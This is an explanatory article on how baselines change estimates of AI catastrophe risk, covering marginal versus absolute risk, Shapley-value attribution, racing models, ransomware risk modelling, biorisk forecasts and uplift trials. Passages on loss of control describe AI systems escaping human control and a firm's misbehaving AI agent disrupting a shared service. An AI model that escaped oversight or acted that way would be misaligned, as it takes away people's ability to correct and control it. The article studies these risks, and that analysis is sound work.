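# Baselines and counterfactuals in national estimates of AI catastrophe risk

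## What does it mean to measure AI risk against a baseline?

An estimate of catastrophe risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a judgement of how likely AI systems are to cause a disaster or help someone else cause one. Companies make these estimates before releasing a new model, and governments make them when deciding which systems to permit and which emergencies to prepare for. The UK's National Risk Register defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. Developers have no agreed figure, but *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) found that their policies address harms of roughly that size. The Forum is an industry association whose members include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

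People who speak of "the risk" from AI may mean either of two quantities. Absolute risk is the total probability of a catastrophe in the world as it is, with all existing AI systems in it. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a given system and the risk in some other world, real or imagined, that serves for comparison. That other world is the baseline. In symbols:

marginal risk = P(catastrophe with the system) − P(catastrophe in the baseline)

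The same subtraction applies to a country, with its whole AI programme in place of the system. Both probabilities must refer to the same kind of event over the same period, such as a year or a decade.

A baseline can be a past date, such as 2023, and anyone can look up which tools people had then. Any other baseline rests on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if some actor had acted differently. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so two careful assessors can disagree about it without either making a mistake.

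### One shop, three baselines

Suppose a trader asks a town council for permission to open a fireworks shop, and the council wants to know how much the shop would change the chance of a serious fire on New Year's Eve. With the shop open, the chance is 7 in 100 (a made-up figure). The council can compare this with the chance in a town with no fireworks, where candles and cookers still start occasional fires. It can instead use a town where people keep fireworks from earlier years in their sheds and nobody can now collect them. Or it can assume that a rival trader will open across the street whatever it decides, and use a town with both the stored fireworks and the rival's shop.

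| Town used for comparison | Chance of a serious fire there | Chance with the new shop open | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fireworks | 1 in 100 | 7 in 100 | 6 in 100 |
| Fireworks already in the sheds | 4 in 100 | 7 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Sheds, plus the rival's shop | 6 in 100 | 7 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The absolute risk is 7 in 100 in every row. The 6 in 100 is all the risk that fireworks add to the town, including the risk of fires started by rockets the new shop didn't sell. The 1 in 100 is only the risk that the new shop adds, but it assumes the rival will have a shop, which the council may also have the power to refuse.

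Estimates of AI risk repeatedly use the same three baselines. The no-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems. Assessors often approximate it with the tools available in 2023, although Meta's first LLaMA language model was already circulating by March of that year. The open-weight baseline is a world that already has every model whose parameters anyone can download. The rival baseline is a world where competitors' systems exist, or are assumed to arrive regardless of what the assessed actor does.

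The sheds stand for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone run and alter the model on their own computers. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can repair the model or withdraw it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the copies. An open-weight model therefore stays in the baseline permanently, while a closed model stays there only as long as its developer keeps it running.

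Baselines can also be fixed or moving. A fixed baseline stays at a stated date, so the council compares every new shop with the last New Year's Eve before anyone sold fireworks. A moving baseline includes each new system once it is out, so the council compares every new shop with the town as the previous shop left it. The Frontier Model Forum sees drawbacks in both. A fixed baseline gives a clear and constant benchmark, but it can hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI. A moving baseline accounts for those changes, but many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

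### Uplift and mitigation

Assessors rarely measure either probability in the formula directly. To some extent, they can measure uplift, which is how much better a person can do a harmful task with an AI system than without it. In a typical study, some people attempt part of the task with the system's help, and researchers compare their results with those of people without it. The measured uplift depends on the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes comparison groups that have no AI help, web search, or other language models. A model may offer a large improvement over web search but very little over last year's model.

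Uplift also depends on who uses the model. A model may turn a beginner into a passable hacker but do nothing for a professional, or it may help only the professional. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), companies often don't make clear which group they mean, and a test that neglects expert attackers can understate the danger.

A mitigation is a measure that lowers the risk from a system, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out misuse or protecting its weights against theft. Engineers in older industries distinguish inherent risk, the level before mitigations, from residual risk, the level after them. Either can be used in the formula as the risk "with the system", and the results may differ widely. The baseline can also change between the two stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023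 baseline to assess a model before mitigations, but allowed itself to reconsider the safeguards it required if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones.

### Why assessors prefer the difference

The usual argument for measuring marginal risk is that absolute risk is too hard to estimate. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) write in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that this is because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little data for estimating their frequency. A comparison can still be informative when both probabilities are uncertain.

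In a simple model, a biological attack requires that somebody attempts it (probability *a*), that the attempt yields a working weapon (probability *b*), and that the attacker then manages to release it (probability *c*). The probability of the attack is *a* × *b* × *c*. If an AI system affects only the making of the weapon, and raises *b* from *b*₀ to *b*₁, the risk grows by a factor of *b*₁/*b*₀, whatever the values of *a* and *c*. An uplift study gives some evidence about that factor, even though nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack.

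The difference is harder to estimate than the ratio, because marginal risk in this model is *a* × *c* × (*b*₁ − *b*₀), which still depends on the unknown quantities *a* and *c*. A doubling may take the risk from one in a million to two in a million, or from one in a hundred to two in a hundred, and a government would want to respond very differently to the two. The ratio also assumes that *a* and *c* stay constant, which is false if easier weapon-making leads more people to try. Most assessors therefore have evidence of a ratio, from which they judge whether the difference is likely to be large.

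Some researchers attempt the full subtraction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that begins with a scenario broken into steps. Modellers first quantify each step for a world in which nobody uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They draw on historical frequencies, past incidents and the opinion of specialists, at least one of whom reviews each scenario in full. They then quantify the steps again with language models in use, and the difference between the two results is the marginal risk. The method requires an absolute estimate of the baseline, so it does not avoid the difficulty that made marginal risk attractive. In scenarios where an AI system escapes human control, the baseline probability is zero because the event cannot happen without AI, so marginal risk equals absolute risk.

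Marginal risk is a difference, so it leaves out the absolute level of risk. A marginal risk of 1 in 100 is compatible with an absolute risk of 2 in 100 or of 60 in 100, and anyone deciding whether to build shelters or stockpile vaccines needs to know which. Marginal risk can also fall while absolute risk rises, because the baseline risk has risen by more.

### Where the term comes from

Comparisons of this kind predate the debate about AI. European transport regulators apply the GAMAB principle (the French initials for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites GAMAB as similar to the use of marginal risk in AI.

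The term's current use in AI policy grew out of the dispute over open-weight models. In a policy brief, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that policymakers should judge these models relative to closed models or existing technologies. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) identifies this recommendation as the brief's main point. They worried that critics were blaming open models for dangers that search engines posed equally. For example, people can get an accurate description of a pathogen from a public website as well as from a language model.

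Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the recommendation into a six-step procedure. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst next presents evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions in the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that incompleteness does not make a study wrong, but that an incomplete study cannot show by itself that open models had raised the risk.

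They also applied the procedure to two cases, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI as well. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since open models could be tuned to a particular victim and the defences were poor. Both judgments date from early 2024, and the one on software flaws is now out of date. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite AI agents that found previously unknown flaws and growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks.

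Kapoor and colleagues built the framework for the narrow question of whether publishing a model's weights adds to the risk of deliberate misuse. They acknowledged that it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits, and that it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. A national estimate that borrows the term has the same limits, and it also extends the idea from one release to a whole country's programme.

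The meaning of marginal risk has shifted. The glossary of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* applies the term to any deployment or release, open or closed, and measures the risk "beyond that already posed by existing models or other technologies", which puts existing AI into the baseline. Williams and colleagues use the term for a difference from any baseline, including human performance or the company's own previous model. The Frontier Model Forum uses it only for comparisons with moving baselines, which it contrasts with a fixed historical standard.

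In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) divide baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems and assumes, for example, 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The no-AI baseline is pre-AI, while the open-weight and rival baselines are post-AI. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify in their published safety policies which kind they were using.

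Amazon's policy asks whether a model provides material uplift beyond publicly available research or "existing tools", which leaves the baseline unclear. The baseline is post-AI if those tools include other companies' models, and pre-AI if they are only textbooks and search engines. Williams and colleagues could conclude only that other models might be included. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* concludes more firmly that most companies compare new models with existing AI rather than with people working without it. Practice may well be heading that way, but wording as loose as Amazon's is too ambiguous to confirm it.

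### What a national estimate can be

A government can state the risk from its AI programme as a probability, as other industries do. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a limit on absolute risk in US aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nuclear engineers can often base their estimates on long records of component failures, but the few numerical estimates for advanced AI come mostly from asking experts.

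Assigning a risk tier requires less precision. Meta's policy, for instance, sorts models into "Moderate", "High" and "Critical" according to how far they could enable a catastrophe in the setting where Meta plans to release them. A tier can also include a baseline. Meta counts only outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' advanced models, so a model that would rank as "Critical" today might rank lower in a year even if the model itself had not changed.

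The third form is a plain judgement that a system is acceptable. In the UK's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". AI developers more often tie the judgement to a capability threshold than to a numerical risk level. The threshold is a level of ability at which a model must have certain mitigations before release. Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only a proxy for risk, because the same ability is more dangerous when attackers are more capable or defences are weaker.

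A government can judge a model acceptable by its absolute risk or its marginal risk. One government may approve a model because the total chance of disaster stays under a fixed ceiling, as in aviation. Another may approve the same model because it adds little to the risk from what anyone can already download, which is closer to the transport rule. The two approvals will look identical unless the governments publish their baselines.

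## How much can an estimate change when only the baseline changes?

Suppose two states agree about every fact that bears on AI risk. One, the leader, has the most capable AI systems, and the other, the follower, has less capable ones. Experts in both states agree on the chance of a catastrophe in a given year in each of five possible worlds. The numbers are invented.

| World | Annual chance of catastrophe (invented) |
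|---|---|
| No AI | 0.3% |
| Open-weight models only | 0.9% |
| Open-weight models and the follower's systems | 1.1% |
| Open-weight models and the leader's systems | 1.3% |
| Everything | 1.4% |

The last row describes the world as it is. Each government now publishes a figure for "the risk from AI", which depends on the baseline the government picks. The differences are in percentage points.

| Baseline | Leader reports | Follower reports |
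|---|---|---|
| None (absolute risk) | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| No AI | 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 points | 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 points |
| Open-weight models | 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4 points | 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 points |
| Open-weight models and the rival's systems | 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.3 points | 1.4 − 1.3 = 0.1 points |

The highest figure is 14 times the lowest. Someone who read both figures as the yearly chance of catastrophe would think that one government expects a catastrophe about every 70 years and the other every 1,000 years, even though they agree. Part of the gap comes from comparing a total risk with a marginal one, but the largest marginal risk is still 11 times the smallest.

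The two states report the same figure against the no-AI baseline because that figure covers all AI, whoever made it. To compare its own programme with a world without AI, a state would need to know the risk in a world with only its own AI systems, which the experts in the example haven't estimated.

### Why the parts don't add up to the whole

The risk is 0.9% without either state's systems and 1.4% with both, so the two states together add 0.5 points. Their separate contributions sum to 0.4 points when measured against the rival baseline and 0.6 points against the open-weight baseline.

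Both discrepancies come from the same 0.1 points of risk. If only the leader withdraws its systems, the risk falls by 0.3 points, and if only the follower does, it falls by 0.1. The remaining 0.1 goes away only if both withdraw. It might come from attackers who prefer the leader's systems but could manage with the follower's. Both states report this shared risk under the open-weight baseline, but neither does under the rival baseline, because the risk would remain if either state withdrew alone.

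This is a case of overdetermination, in which several actors would each have brought about the harm, so removing any one changes little. Whether that excuses any of them is a moral and legal question that the arithmetic doesn't settle. A leader that takes the follower's conduct as given is right to think that it can remove 0.3 points by stopping. But a negotiator should expect a treaty under which both stopped to remove 0.5 points, a quarter more than the sum of the two reports' figures.

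Climate scientists have the same trouble when they divide global warming among countries. They usually run a climate model with and without one country's emissions, using the run without them as the baseline. Methane makes this inaccurate, because each extra tonne traps less heat when the air already holds more of the gas. Wheatley (2025, *Methane and the Warming Blame Game*) applied the method to 14 groups of countries plus international aviation and shipping, and the contributions added up to about 3% less than total warming. The shortfall equals the warming from about 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, far more than most countries have ever emitted. The opposite method, which keeps only one country's emissions, gives contributions that add up to more than total warming.

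To account for the missing warming, Wheatley used a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, rather than scaling every contribution up by the same proportion. In the two-state example, proportional scaling would turn 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.375 and 0.125. Wheatley objects that the missing warming isn't spread evenly. The shortfall was about 3% for the group that includes the United States, but between 8% and 14% for countries with a lot of methane in their emissions, such as New Zealand and Ireland. Proportional scaling would therefore attribute to some countries warming that others caused.

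### Dividing the total with the Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a total among contributors. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add across every order in which the contributors could join. Lloyd Shapley described it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Two states can join in only two orders. If the leader comes first, it adds 0.4 points and the follower then adds 0.1. If the follower comes first, it adds 0.2 and the leader then adds 0.3. The shares are the averages:

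leader: (0.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.35 points

follower: (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15 points

They sum to 0.5, as they should. Each state pays for the risk that only it adds, plus half of the shared tenth.

The rule is the only one that satisfies three assumptions, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry states as axioms. First, the shares must sum to the total, and a contributor who makes no difference must get nothing. Second, contributors with identical effects must get identical shares. Third, if an analyst calculates shares of expected deaths from biological attacks and from cyberattacks separately, each contributor's two shares must add up to its share of the combined expected deaths.

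A state could accept the axioms and still reject its share, because the rule does not specify the baseline. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to trace a disaster among interacting AI agents back to specific actions, and it also has to define a "safe baseline" to measure from. The calculation for the two states started from a baseline of 0.9%, so it assigns whoever published the open-weight models none of the 0.6 points between that world and the one without AI. If most of those models came from the leader's companies, the follower would have good reason to object.

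The follower might also object that the leader's systems were there first. In historical order, the follower added only 0.1 points, but the rule ignores order and assigns it 0.15. In *Shapley values*, a post about how to credit donors and charities, Sempere (2019) expects this to be the rule's most controversial feature, but defends it. Sempere imagines a donor who waits until somebody else has paid half the cost of a project, then pays the other half and takes credit for the whole benefit. If order counted, states could do the same to avoid blame, and each would want to be counted last.

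Shares also depend on who counts as one contributor. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity and a government together get 500,000 extra people vaccinated, and the charity's share is 250,000. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000. The two-state example has the same weakness. Suppose the leader's systems come from two companies, either of which could supply the full 0.4 points alone. Counting the companies separately gives each about 0.183 points, so the leader's side has a combined share of 0.367 and the follower has 0.133, although the total risk hasn't changed.

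The follower may also think that splitting the shared tenth equally is too generous to a state with much better systems. People react similarly to a case in *Responsibility and blame*, where a different rule assigns two polluters half the responsibility each even though one dumped 900 pounds and the other dumped less. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses Shapley values to divide a group's responsibility, but acknowledges that some philosophers doubt it can always be divided. Wheatley presents the climate shares as shares of causation only, and says that responsibility requires further value judgements.

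The biggest obstacle may be practical. The rule needs an estimate for every possible combination of contributors, which means four estimates for two states but 1,024 for ten developers. A climate model can supply these estimates. Wheatley needed 154 hours of computing to handle 15 groups under 256 versions of the model. Nobody has a comparable model of AI catastrophe, so experts would have to guess the risk in hundreds of hypothetical worlds. The resulting shares would look much more precise than those guesses.

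### Three developers and one disaster

Overdetermination hides a fifth of the added risk in the two-state example, and can hide nearly all of it when each actor is very likely to cause the disaster alone.

The machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger has argued against using marginal risk to justify building dangerous systems. One of Krueger's arguments was that the world has only three to ten leading AI developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is an intolerable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably intolerable too. A reader replied with a counterexample.

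Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. Each has a 10% chance of aligning its system, which here means making it safe enough that it doesn't. The first to succeed in building such a system decides the outcome, because an aligned system would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and nine times in ten the first system is deadly, so the chance of doom is 0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28%. The same calculation works for fewer developers:

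| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of doom | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The developers are identical, so each can report a marginal risk of 2.88 points against a world that has the other two. The three reports sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk. If each developer instead used a world with no developers as its baseline, it would report 72 points, and the three reports would sum to 216, which is impossible for a probability. The Shapley value gives each developer 29.76 points, a third of the total, which is also what Krueger's rule of thumb implied.

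In a more extreme example from Sempere, ten people each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and publish it, and the first copy does all the damage. No one person's choice changes the total harm, because the other nine would have published anyway, but each person's Shapley value is a tenth of it.

Krueger accepted the correction but noted that the rule of thumb works better when the risks are small. If three developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97% and the third developer would add 0.98 points, almost exactly a third. The reader's example assumes that each developer is more likely than not to destroy the world, in which case the danger itself would be more alarming than the problem of attributing it.

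The example also assumes that a third competitor leaves the first two just as careful as before. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what happens when it doesn't. In their model *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI, and a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other, from 0 to 1. When no team knows how skilled any of them is, and each chooses its best response to the others, the chance of disaster is

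1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

When *μ* and *e* are both 1, a team on its own has nobody to beat, so it takes full precautions and causes no disaster. The chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 67% with three. The third team adds about 17 percentage points, almost six times as much as in the reader's example, although in both cases the first system alone determines the outcome.

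In the two-team case, the rival baseline has the opposite problem. The danger comes from the race and neither team could produce it alone, so each team adds 50 points to a world that has only the other. The two reports therefore sum to 100 points, although the actual risk is 50%. Two states that measured themselves against each other in this situation would overstate their joint contribution.

In the model, adding teams can also reduce the danger, provided each team knows its own skill but not the others' and skill matters enough. Only the weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues describe the model as simplified, and its percentages are only illustrations. But it gives a reason to doubt any estimate that changes the number of competitors and holds their behaviour fixed.

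### Misuse and loss of control

How much the risks from several systems overlap also depends on the kind of catastrophe. In misuse, an attacker who can choose between two AI systems will usually pick the more helpful one, so the other makes little difference. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) named rules of this sort in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a study of public goods. Under a best-shot rule the largest contribution determines the total, and under a weakest-link rule the smallest does. Misuse risk may follow a best-shot rule, with the most helpful accessible system determining the risk. Safeguards are closer to a weakest link, because an attacker choosing among equally capable systems needs only one that doesn't refuse.

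Policy proposals already rely on this reasoning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible. It recommends the heaviest testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for releases well below that level.

Accessibility matters because if the leader's best system refuses to help with a weapon and the follower's weaker system agrees, the weaker one may determine the risk. A second system can also add danger by reaching people who couldn't get the first, or by helping with a step the first does poorly. The best-shot rule is therefore an approximation that works best when the same attackers can get the same kind of help from every system.

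Loss of control works differently. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No attacker chooses among the systems, and each one may escape whatever the others do. If system *i* has an independent chance *p*ᵢ of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

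*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses a continuous version of this formula for a less severe event, in which one firm's misbehaving AI agent disrupts a software service that many firms share. Incidents occur at random, at a rate that rises with total misbehaviour *X*, and one serious incident is enough to cause the common loss. The probability of that loss is 1 − e^(−*ξX*), where *ξX* is the expected number of serious incidents. Doubling that number from 0.01 to 0.02 almost doubles the probability, from 1.0% to 2.0%, but doubling it from 3 to 6 raises the probability only from 95% to 99.8%. When risks are small, then, the total risk is close to the sum of the independent chances of losing control, and overdetermination is rare.

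The two-state example can be recalculated under each structure. Take the same first four worlds, and let only the risk with everything change:

| | Best system sets the risk | Original example | Independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with everything | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Leader, against the rival baseline | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Follower, against the rival baseline | 0 | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
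| Sum of the two reports | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| What the two states really add | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |

In the last column, the states report practically the same figures whether the baseline is open weights alone or also includes the rival. In the first column, including the rival makes a large difference, because the follower then reports that its programme adds nothing, and half of what the two states add appears in neither report. The original example falls between these two columns, as a country's programme probably would if it created both kinds of danger.

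The rule of thumb also assumes independence, a strong assumption that Krueger named as its second flaw. Developers use similar technology, so if one developer's alignment method fails, the others' may fail for the same reason. The three-developer example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the first system no longer protects the world from later ones, so every developer who succeeds in building one is a separate danger. If their alignment attempts succeed or fail independently, each developer has a 72% chance of causing doom, the total rises to 97.8%, and the third developer adds 5.6 points. If they all rely on one method that works for everybody or for nobody, the total returns to 89.28%, and the third developer again adds 2.88 points.

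## What does comparison with a world without AI show?

A comparison with a world without AI shows how much danger AI as a whole has added, so nobody has to divide that danger among developers. But that world no longer exists, and assessors have to reconstruct it. They can use records from the years before criminals had useful AI, ask experts to imagine it, or run experiments in which some people work without AI.

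### Building the baseline from records

SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management, starts from records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025) sets out its general procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to hacking.

Modellers first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations. Modellers discard the unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists breaking into well-guarded defence networks, and favour attacks that have happened before, because there are records of them. Murray and colleagues kept nine. In the simplest, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 gets into a small firm's email and changes the bank details on an invoice. Others involve stolen passwords, floods of traffic that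 knock a bank offline, and ransomware, where criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. In the most advanced, state hackers sabotage electricity networks or steal secrets.

Every scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, modellers split the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. They estimate the chance that each step works if the previous one did, then multiply these chances because the attack works only if every step does. They then join the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities of each quantity depend on the quantities that point to it. The ability of the attackers' AI points to the other factors, so a modeller can change that input and recalculate the estimate.

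One scenario is ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues drew on police reports, security companies' surveys and past cases. They estimated that without useful AI, ten gangs would each attempt 200 attacks a year, that 6.4% would succeed, and that each success would cost the victim about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They checked this against what else they knew about the trade. The figures imply that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they found plausible. If everyone in the business earned at that rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million recorded for 2024.

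The SaferAI team tested its specialist review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. An alert reviewer can catch invented numbers but can't make up for poor records. For example, security companies' figures ranged from about $550,000 to $2.7 million for the average ransom, and from 30% to more than half for the share of victims who pay.

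### Adding AI back in

The modellers then estimate the factors again for attackers who have AI. Few records of real attacks show how much AI contributed, so SaferAI relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks, arranged by difficulty. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to suppose that an AI system could solve every task up to a given task, and then to estimate factors such as the number of gangs and how often they would attack.

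Estimating one scenario took the experts weeks, so they covered only ransomware attacks on smaller firms. The team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five simulated experts for all nine scenarios. The table gives the modellers' best estimates for a world without AI and the simulated experts' most likely values for a world with it.

| Ransomware against smaller firms | Without useful AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves all the benchmark tasks |
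|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that the last step, locking the files, succeeds | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Modest changes have a large combined effect when they are multiplied together. With the first two rows alone, the number of attacks rises from 2,000 a year to about 2,600, and then to 4,500.

The total damage is far less certain. With the best AI of late 2025, the simulated total ranges from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, and its most likely value is $103 million. The $1 million difference between that value and the $102 million baseline doesn't measure AI's effect, because the baseline comes from a single multiplication, while $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution whose average is much higher. When Murray and colleagues compared averages instead, AI raised the risk in this scenario and six others.

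The human experts estimated a much larger increase than the simulated ones, in some places more than ten times as large. In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts' reasoning was that current AI might hinder skilled hackers. Part of the fall also comes from the method, because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's and excluded the very costly outcomes that had raised its average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

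The baseline may also include some effects of AI, though it is supposed to describe attackers whose AI can't solve even the easiest benchmark task. Most of its data come from before criminals widely used AI, but some of the ransom figures come from 2025, when Murray and colleagues could already cite hackers who had received real help from AI. If AI contributed to those losses, the baseline is too high and the estimate of added risk is too low.

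### Asking forecasters

Biological attacks have left too few records for this approach. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting track records, to estimate the probabilities directly. The event was a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people.

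The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that language models had gained several abilities, including solving practical virology problems as well as a top team of virologists. The abilities therefore add 1.2 percentage points, which raises the expected frequency from about once in 330 years to about once in 67. The assumption was plausible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

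The study's baseline leaves out the listed abilities but not necessarily all AI, because weaker language models could exist in both worlds. The 1.2-point difference between the two forecasts may also reflect more than these abilities. A world in which language models match top virologists by 2028 probably has better AI for making vaccines too, and perhaps more people who know how to misuse AI. Forecasters may take all of this into account.

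The Institute also asked how mitigations would change the risk. Anyone who uses such forecasts has to check whether a mitigation affects one world or both. If a language model refuses dangerous requests, only the world with AI becomes safer, but checks on orders for synthetic DNA make an attack harder in both worlds. In an invented example, such checks cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.6% with the new AI abilities and from 0.3% to 0.1% without them. With the checks in place, the abilities add 0.5 percentage points. An assessor who compared the new 0.6% with the old 0.3% would report only 0.3 points, because the baseline would leave out the checks.

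### Comparing people with and without AI

Experiments can directly measure uplift, the extra help AI gives an attacker, but this is only one part of the risk of an epidemic. Early experiments found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet in planning a biological threat, too small to distinguish from chance. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model.

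Three trials published in 2026 were larger or longer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues), novices worked in a real laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), novices worked on biology problems on a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of them at Amazon), people with a little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and specialists graded the plans.

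| Trial | Participants | Tasks | What the control group could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, and forums they could read but not post in | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of problems, some allowing up to 13 hours | The web, without chatbots or Google's AI summaries | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
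| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts with limited training | Written attack plans | A traditional search engine | Confirmed uplift in radiological plans only |

The laboratory trial covered skills a person would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. Its result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

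The fourfold gain on computer tasks is compatible with the small gain in the laboratory. A language model can answer a written question for the user, but in the laboratory the user still has to keep cells alive and handle liquids accurately. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On the computer tasks, language models working alone often outperformed novices using them, so the novices were getting less from the models than they could have. Users with more practice might gain more in both settings.

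Neither ratio can go directly into an estimate of catastrophe risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The simple model of an attack, which multiplies the chances of attempting, making and releasing a weapon, implies that risk would rise fivefold if the chance of making one did. The forecasters' doubling would follow, for example, if novices accounted for a quarter of the baseline risk and AI helped no one else, since 5 × ¼ + ¾ = 2. If AI also helps experts, who start much closer to success, a trial with novices misses that part of the risk.

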